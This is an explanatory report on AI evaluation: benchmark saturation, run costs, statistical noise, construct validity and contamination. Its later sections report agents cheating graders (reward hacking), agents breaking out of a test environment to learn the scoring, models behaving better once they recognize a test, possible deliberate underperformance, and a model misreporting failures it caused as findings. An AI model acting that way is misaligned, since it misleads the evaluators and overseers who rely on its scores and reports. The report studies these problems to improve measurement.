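Money alone wouldn't have made the year much shorter. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. That is affordable, but Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part. Self-contained long tasks are also hard to invent, because most work that takes weeks depends on colleagues and on decisions made along the way. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of long tasks in which models rebuild existing programs, but it seems to have partly saturated while they were still developing it.

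### Paying for expert review

Many benchmarks consist of questions or bug fixes and don't require measuring how long people take to do them, which avoids part of this work. Experts still have to write and check the tasks, and checking can take more work than it seems.

OpenAI's screening of candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews, an average of about ten reviews per problem kept. The benchmark was in use for about a year and a half before OpenAI advised against using it, based on an audit that took at least 828 more reviews.

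Mistakes left in an evaluation do more harm as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from genetics to international law, came out in 2020. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. This hardly mattered when the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. A gap of two points between them could easily be noise, and developers have stopped reporting the score.

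Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. He and his coauthors tested candidate questions on the best models of the time and kept ones that the models got wrong. This selection made the exam difficult and partly explains the low first scores. The best score was 13.4% at release in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026.

Selecting questions this way adds work, because the authors have to discard whatever current models can answer. The work increases with each generation of models. An expert has to write two questions for every one that survives if models can answer half of them, and 20 if models can answer 95%.

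### How long benchmarks stay useful

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance alone could produce. Their index is

*S* = exp(−(gap / standard error)²),

which is close to 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart and close to 0 when they are clearly different. They called saturation high at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

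This figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted questions. They treated a benchmark of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. If the benchmark is treated as having 100 questions, the gap between the models has a standard error of 4.4 points and the index is about 0.8, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points, the index is practically zero, and the two models are easy to distinguish. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order from most to least saturated hardly changed, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks wear out first than about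 how many have worn out.

Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be highly saturated, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The share was about 55% among benchmarks more than five years old and about 43% among those released in the previous two years, so by this measure many benchmarks wear out within two years.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping the questions secret helps prevent saturation, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Most encouragingly, benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out unfamiliar rules.

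Since then, the ARC-AGI puzzles have also been wearing out. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. By November 2026, 18 months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The third version, in which the player has to discover the rules of small interactive worlds, came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of the worlds, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The best models' scores therefore still differ in the standard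 setup, but they are already most of the way to 100%.

### An eleven-month race

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and an evaluator releases a suite whose hardest tasks take people 320 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will reach 320 hours after three doublings, or 10.8 months.

With *β* = 1, the model initially passes 11% of the hardest tasks. Its pass rate on them rises to 20%, 33% and then 50% with each successive doubling. At that point the suite has no tasks beyond the model's horizon, and the upper end of the margin of error starts to rise sharply, as it did for Opus 4.6.

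To leave the same room above the new horizon, the next suite needs tasks that take a person 2,560 hours. At $50 an hour, timing one person on a task would cost $128,000, up from $16,000. With four people per task and 20 tasks, the total would be about $10 million. A large developer could pay that easily, but a nonprofit might find it much harder.

The bigger problem is that 2,560 hours is 64 weeks of full-time work for one person. In that time, the horizon would double about four more times and pass 5,000 hours, so the task would be too short to test the models before the first person had finished it. Hiring more people wouldn't help, because each of them has to do the whole task. A team could share it and finish sooner, but the evaluator would then be measuring how long a team takes.

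Writing the tasks takes time as well. If a suite takes a year to build, horizons grow about tenfold in that time, so the evaluator has to plan for models with horizons about ten times as long as those of any model it can test.

These numbers depend on how quickly AI time horizons double. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, the first suite would last 21 months. Nobody knows whether the recent pace will hold for tasks that take people months, and doubling a task's length may not add the same difficulty at every length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold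 increases. A suite of very long tasks would wear out sooner than calculated if difficulty rises slowly with length in that range, and later if it rises steeply.

### Ways to keep up

Timing people is the part of the work that grows fastest, and an evaluator could stop doing it. METR already relies on estimates for most of its long tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that experts set the times for 29% of the whole suite. The two researchers' method estimates a task's difficulty from both its human time and which models pass it. If only the strongest models can do a task, it is probably hard, however long it takes a person. Epoch AI's index of capabilities doesn't use human times.

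METR's results are popular partly because people outside the field can understand a measure like "about a working week". A score on an abstract scale loses that advantage, and it doesn't supply new tasks either. If the best models pass every task in a suite, no statistical method can show how much harder a task they could do.

Evaluators can make some tasks longer without writing new ones. In MirrorCode, for example, they can pick a bigger program for the model to rebuild. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of tools for biologists, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer weeks. But such tasks cover only one kind of work, and METR found them less representative than the ones in its main suite.

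Tasks with an open-ended score can also last longer. Scores on the RE-Bench problems can keep rising, but to compute a horizon METR converts each score to a pass or a fail and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. Once models pass every time, these problems add little more to the horizon calculation, but the raw scores could still show which model does better. An evaluator could keep using the same problem for as long as anyone can find improvements, though the results would no longer be measured in human hours.

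Having models write the new tasks would help most, but Newsroom America reports that when models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful.

A saturated benchmark can still serve as a regression eval, since a drop from 92% to 85% is a clear warning that something has broken. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can even be good news, because if the test was sound, the models may have mastered the task. But a saturated test can't show a developer how far a new model's abilities go beyond the last one's, which is what METR built its suite to measure.

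## What it costs to run an evaluation

An evaluator pays once to write a task and time people on it, but pays to run it again with every new model, scaffold and setting. An agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens in one rollout, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only a short reply.

### The price of a single run

The best public figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests many models on the same agent benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 rollouts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 per rollout at September 2025 prices. Costs varied widely by benchmark. A run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while a run of Online Mind2Web, in which agents use websites, cost more than $450.

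*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 Hugging Face article by the EvalEval Coalition, compares these figures with the costs of other benchmarks. Spending more didn't reliably produce a better score. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right.

The scaffold can affect the cost a lot. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and scored 42%, though the two runs differed in model as well as scaffold. Hugging Face also cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic that found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes that difference to the scaffold.

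In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three popular scaffolds while keeping the model fixed. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but the difference was under 10% with Claude Opus 5.5.

The cost depends on the model because a scaffold sends the whole conversation again at every step. If the fixed instructions take *b* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, a rollout of *n* steps sends

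*nb* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a few extra steps can cost more than long instructions. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions each time, and a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, that comes to 10 million tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 7 million in Claude Code. Liu and Han did find that the lightest scaffold used the most tokens with this model. Providers give a discount on text they have recently processed, which softens the effect, but the discount ranges from about 70% to 97%.

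Short agent tasks have become cheap to run. Liu and Han paid about 40 cents per attempt to run Claude Opus 5.5 on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that HAL's most expensive run on 50 tasks from the same benchmark, with the older Claude Opus 4.1, cost $32 per task. The scaffolds differ and HAL's figures may leave out discounts, so the price hasn't necessarily fallen 80-fold. Running each of the 353 security tasks in *SecProbe* (2026) once with nine models in two scaffolds is budgeted at about $5,000, or roughly 80 cents per attempt. Having a model write those tasks would cost about $226.

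Longer tasks cost far more. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), an agent has up to 12 hours to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. At March 2025 prices, each attempt with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, and human experts needed tens of hours to grade one paper. A smaller model, o3-mini, graded them for $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. o1 was barely more accurate as a judge and would have cost $830 per paper. Hugging Face estimates that a full run costs about $9,500.

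A cheaper version of PaperBench grades the code without running it and costs about $4,200. It is a poor substitute for the original, because the correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48.

Some benchmarks require training new models from scratch. The Well tests designs for neural networks that simulate physical systems, such as fluids and supernovae. To test one design, researchers train it on 16 datasets at five settings, for 12 hours each. These 80 training runs take 960 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost about $2,400. In MLE-bench, an agent has 24 hours to work on each of 75 data-science competitions. Running the full benchmark once takes 1,800 hours of chip time, and doing so with o1-preview cost about $5,500. A cheaper language model would lower the cost but wouldn't reduce the chip time.

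### Why one run isn't enough

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even if nobody changed anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

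Models usually choose each token partly at random. Bjarnason and colleagues turned this randomness off in half of their runs, but the scores still varied, because tiny rounding differences can change which token the model chooses. Two rollouts of one task were identical for 93 tokens. In one, the agent then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

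For a typical agent in the 60,000 rollouts, the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of *d* points, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

15.7 × (1.5/*d*)²

runs of each version. That is 9 runs for an improvement of two points and 36 for one point. At 40 cents per attempt, running two versions 36 times each on 500 tasks would cost $14,400.

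Those runs all used the same 500 tasks, so the calculation covers only luck in the rollouts. Luck also affects which tasks end up in the benchmark. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model that passes 60% of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the model's true pass rate on tasks of this kind could easily be 54% or 66%.

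The margin is wider for a comparison, because both scores have sampling error. If two models each pass about 60% of a separate set of *n* tasks, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/*n*). With 200 tasks each, that is almost 10 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,050 tasks per model.

Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they make a test more sensitive at no extra cost. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

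Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the models pass and fail the same tasks. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs half as many tasks, about 1,025. Liu and Han found that two models in the same scaffold typically disagreed on 26% of their 45 hard tasks, which would put the number at about 1,110. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for working out in advance how large a difference a test can detect.

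Most agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two scaffolds, while one with 45 tasks has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. A statistically significant difference in one run can also disappear when runs are combined. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, one scaffold scored 3.4 points lower than another, which was statistically significant. With both runs combined, none of the differences was significant.

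Running the same tasks again improves the precision of a score less than adding new tasks does. Suppose a model always passes half of 200 tasks, never passes a quarter of them, and passes the remaining quarter 40% of the time, for an average score of 60%. More runs reduce the effect of chance on that last quarter, but the evaluation still covers only 200 tasks. Ten runs lower the standard error only from 3.5 points to about 3. An evaluator who treated the results as 2,000 independent tasks would wrongly calculate 1.1 points. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one that evaluators typically report.

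### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated runs also show how reliable a model is. Evaluators measure this by comparing pass@k (success in at least one of *k* tries) with pass^k (success in all of them). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on all eight tries less than 25% of the time. Hugging Face describes this as a fall from 60% on a single run to 25% over eight.

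If every try at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the model would pass a task eight times in a row only 0.6⁸ = 1.7% of the time. The real figure is much higher because some tasks are easier than others. If *pᵢ* is the chance of passing task *i*, the single-run score is the average of *pᵢ*, while pass^8 is the average of *pᵢ*⁸. A model that always passes a quarter of the tasks and passes each of the others 47% of the time has a single-run score of 60% and a pass^8 of 25%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always passes. Its pass@8 is over 99%.

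In this example, a company could safely hand the agent a quarter of the work but should keep the rest away from it. A company that saw only the 60% might instead expect the agent to fail four customers in ten on any request. Real agents also show large gaps between these measures. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested passed 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. For a stronger model, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

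*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, reports both pass@8 and pass^8 for every model. Measuring either takes at least eight runs. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs would raise the cost of HAL's original tests from $40,000 to about $320,000 and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. HAL has paused testing new models to work on reliability.

### Running fewer tasks

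An evaluator can save money by running part of a benchmark and estimating the results of the rest. This method, called benchmark compression, works very well on fixed sets of questions. Testing one model on HELM, a suite of 42 kinds of test that Stanford released in 2022, could cost over $10,000. Researchers later found that they could get nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores with an error of about 2%.

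Such large savings are possible because many questions test the same abilities, and because precision depends mainly on how many questions remain rather than on their share of the original benchmark. Keeping 100 of 14,000 questions cuts the cost by a factor of 140, but an agent benchmark may have only 200 tasks, so keeping 100 only halves the cost. Agents' results also depend on the scaffold, so past results are a less reliable guide to which tasks a new agent will pass.

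Ndzomga tested agents on only the benchmark tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, since tasks of medium difficulty best tell agents apart. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a saving of 2 to 3.5 times. On six HAL benchmarks, it would cut the cost per agent by about $450, from roughly $720.

The reduced tests were better at ranking agents than at estimating their scores. With scaffolds missing from the earlier data, the best methods of choosing tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but they explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% in the easiest test. Ranking may be enough for a company choosing between agents, but a developer checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold needs the score itself. The misranked pairs are also probably the ones with the closest scores, and developers often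 need to compare a model with a slightly improved version of it.

The rule requires five to ten full runs before it can save anything. It also requires enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four out of 65. A big jump in ability can also make the chosen tasks too easy.

A random subset of a benchmark's tasks can estimate the full score surprisingly well. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested this on 70 benchmarks. With 10% of the tasks, the average error was 3.2 points on text benchmarks and 5.5 on agent benchmarks. Most random subsets gave small errors, but a few were much too easy or too hard. Because models tend to fail the same tasks, such a subset shifts all their scores in the same direction, so it affects their ranking less than their scores. Their method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and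 uses the results of a few cheap models to pick a representative one. This cut the average errors to 2.7 and 4.8 points.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on compression and concludes that no single amount is safe to cut from every benchmark. Some methods choose each task based on the results so far, or stop testing once the answer is clear. These save a lot when one model is far better than another, but comparing two similar models may require almost the full benchmark. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead saves money within each task by stopping a rollout early and predicting how it would have ended. For benchmarks that require training models from scratch, Hugging Face knows of no general way to get the same result for less money.

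### Who can afford it

These sums are small for the largest developers. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. HAL's original tests cost less than 0.1% of that, and running them all eight times would cost less than 1%. The share is larger for small models that developers test often during training. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released 154 saved versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, and researchers have noted that testing every saved version can cost more than the training did.

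Even a large developer can lose time waiting for evaluation results. HAL cut its testing from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, but adding machines doesn't shorten a single rollout. With 12-hour PaperBench attempts, a team that needs results before each of three changes waits a day and a half in total. Methods that choose each task based on earlier results can lengthen the wait, because they run fewer tasks but can't run them all at once.

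For universities and outside evaluators, cost can decide which models they test. HAL had money from several funders and free credits from OpenAI, but its team tested Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web instead of the more expensive Claude Opus 4.1, which it estimated would cost about $20,000 to run. Running six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000.

Budgets also affect what researchers know about evaluation itself. Bjarnason and colleagues, who work at a Swedish university, used models with freely available weights for their 60,000 rollouts and ran two of the models themselves, so the noise they measured may not be typical of the strongest models. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times in the same scaffold on their 45 hard tasks, and it passed 36, 37 and 36 of them. That suggests less noise, but three runs are too few to be sure.

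Money isn't always enough to complete an evaluation. OpenAI's researchers couldn't finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PaperBench because Anthropic limited how much they could use the model.

Outsiders could save money by sharing results. Developers, universities and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for publishing the results of every task, so that others can reuse them. Ndzomga's study was possible only because the results of each task were public for HAL and another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. But someone still has to pay for the first run of each new model, and if only its developer can afford to, everyone else has to rely on the developer's results.

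## Whether scores measure what they are taken to measure

More runs and tasks make a score more precise, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. If models can pass a reasoning test by recalling answers, ten thousand questions will give a precise estimate of how well they recall answers.

### Construct validity

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of AI models. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or tendency that people take it to measure. A medical exam can have a perfect answer key and still be a poor test of whether a model can diagnose a frightened patient who leaves out half the symptoms.

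An invalid test can make a developer's models worse, while a slow one only delays progress. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the chosen version will on average be 1.54*r* standard deviations better than a typical one. That is a gain of 1.4 when *r* is 0.9 and about 0.5 when *r* is 0.3, so the developer would progress faster with the better test even if each round took twice as long. If *r* is negative, the model gets worse every round while its score goes up. For example, models used as judges tend to prefer long answers, so a developer who relies on one could end up with a model that pads its answers.

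Researchers can look for some of these problems by comparing benchmarks with each other. Several math benchmarks should give similar results, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than they agree with tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. A simple model of this treats a score as

score = *λ* × ability + error,

where *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. With everything measured in standard deviations, and with unrelated errors, the correlation between two benchmarks of the same ability is the product of their *λ*s. Two math tests with *λ*s of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If both correlate just as strongly with a law exam, they are probably measuring something more general than math. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks.

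A single overall score can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee split the group's capability index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and set a record in math, but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company choosing between the two for coding would have picked the weaker model if it had relied on the overall index.

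The largest study of construct validity in AI is *Measuring what Matters* (2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. Around half of the benchmarks were meant to measure concepts with vague or disputed definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The review ends with a checklist and eight recommendations, the first of which is to define clearly what the benchmark measures.

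These counts describe what researchers reported, so some of the benchmarks may be better than their articles suggest. But outsiders often can't tell whether they are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI examined eight benchmarks for its October 2026 reviews. It verified one, called three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

### Contamination

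Test questions get into training data because people post them with their answers in code repositories, papers and online discussions. If a model can solve 60% of new tasks and has memorized the answers to a fifth of a benchmark, it will score 68%. Later models are more likely to have been trained on a given test, so contamination can also make progress look faster than it is.

Mercor recently wrote additional tasks in the style of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and kept them private. Five models scored between 13 and 27 percentage points lower on Mercor's version than on the public one. Grok 4.6 had the highest public score of the five, at 86.0%, but scored 61.8% on the private tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score, at 78.6%, but the highest private one, at 65.3%.

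If Mercor's tasks were just harder, all five scores would fall, but the model in last place probably wouldn't move to first. The reversal suggests that the other four models had an advantage on the public tasks, either because they had seen answers or because their developers had tuned them for that kind of work. But Mercor's tasks may also call for different skills, and Mercor earns money by making tasks like these, so the reversal isn't proof.

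The usual remedy is to keep tasks private or write new ones after a model has finished training. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, and anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the developer the tasks.

### Reward hacking

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two Gemini models come from the same company, so one model's cheating rate is a poor guide to the rate of another from the same developer.

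Differences this large can distort a comparison. Suppose two models can each solve 40% of a set of tasks without cheating. If one never cheats and the other gets past the grader by cheating on half of the tasks it can't solve, they will score 40% and 70%. But an evaluator can't correct another benchmark's scores by subtracting Gray Swan's rates, because how often a model cheats depends on how many opportunities the tasks give it.

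Evaluators can use a second model to look for cheating in the transcripts and count the runs that contain it as failures. METR had AI review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 and found many cases of cheating. This method works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing and the evaluator has defined cheating clearly.

Models may also try to find out how a test works. METR found that OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

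### Models that recognize a test

Tests often differ from ordinary use in ways a model can detect. For example, an invented company may have only three employees and one suspicious email, or the instructions may be unusually tidy. Models have also been trained on a lot of text about AI testing. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the test will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

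In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models were told to look for tests, so the study measures whether they can recognize one when asked, not how often they do so while working.

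Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's testing released with it in September 2025, examines whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model said that it might be in a test, and it generally behaved unusually well after saying so. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model linked to recognizing tests, bad behavior became somewhat more common in some cases. Evaluators can use this method to estimate how much recognition affects behavior, but only if they have access to the model's internals.

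Making tests more realistic also helps, but tests of dangerous behavior often need situations that are rare in real use, and developers can't safely make all of them real.

A model could also recognize a test of dangerous abilities and fail it on purpose. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model probably wasn't doing this. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. An outside evaluator who uses such a checklist has to trust the developer's answers.

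### Scores that are too low

A model can also fail because of the evaluator's poor elicitation, the term researchers use for getting a model to show its full ability. When the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job in early 2026, he spent 30 to 60 minutes per task getting the agents to do it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that he could have done much more, but wanted to reflect how he normally used AI. That is a reasonable way to find out what AI does for a busy researcher, but a poor way to test whether a model is dangerous, because it could miss abilities that more effort would reveal.

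Better elicitation can also be mistaken for a better model. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but the newer models had stronger scaffolds. Running the earlier agent's model in the new scaffold would show how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. If the earlier model scored 6%, for example, the scaffold would account for 3.5 of the 13.3 percentage points.

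The computers that run a test can change its result. A coding agent works in a container with limited memory, and the system may stop the container if a program briefly exceeds the limit. The agent then fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. More memory also lets the agent use heavier software and cruder methods. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by six percentage points between the strictest and most generous set-ups. The leading models' scores often differ by less than that. Publishing the memory, processor and time limits lets others match them, but it doesn't settle which limits are right.

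### Benchmarks and real work

GDPval was meant to be closer to real work than earlier benchmarks, and hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build it. GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the benchmark came out, but AI still had only a muted effect on the economy. Ho thinks benchmarks in general have this problem. Evaluators want to rerun them quickly and cheaply, so they choose clear, self-contained tasks, and the results don't carry over to messier jobs.

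Scores on different work benchmarks can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.5% on the public version of GDPval but completed only 8.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The benchmarks cover different jobs, and the freelance projects include 3D modeling and video, which are hard for models that work mainly with text. A company that uses a benchmark to estimate how much work AI can do will therefore get an answer that depends mostly on which work the benchmark includes.

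Benchmark tasks don't always reflect what people do at work. APEX-Agents is a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. Epoch AI notes that professionals created its tasks from scratch, with AI used to help make them harder. This made the benchmark more useful for telling models apart, but possibly less representative of ordinary work in these fields.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could hand it over to a model.

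The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such small token budgets that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

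A model that scores 82% on individual requirements can still fail most tasks if every requirement matters. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. In practice, the requirements aren't independent, and some failures take only a minute to fix, but someone still has to find them.

Epoch's test is also limited. It covers a handful of tasks at one research group, and the graders do the same kind of work themselves. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. But the test did show a large difference between two models that looked equal on benchmarks, which could matter a lot to someone choosing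 between them.

### The ceiling and the floor

Most benchmarks are built to find the hardest thing a model can do. People who depend on a model also need to know how often it fails at something easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google call the first the model's ceiling and the second its floor.

Kelly and colleagues' exam has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the researchers asked each question several times and in slightly different forms, and gave credit only if the model was right consistently, the average for the five fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

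The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had gotten wrong, so these models would probably fail less often on easy questions chosen at random. Still, a model that can prove a difficult theorem may misread a simple picture, and a harder math test wouldn't detect that weakness. This matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone for a day, because a long job contains many easy steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish the job only 37% of the time.

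### OpenAI's records of real research

Developers can also study the work that their own employees give to AI. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 come from real requests by its researchers. The success rate was 46% on research tasks that would probably take a person two to four hours, and 35% on those that would probably take four to eight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the method. An AI system reads the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether the agent succeeded.

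The requests are real, which avoids the problem of invented tasks, but the measurements are rough. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which makes the agents look better than they are if failures are harder to confirm than successes. Researchers have also started giving agents longer and more ambitious work, so an agent can improve without its success rate rising much.

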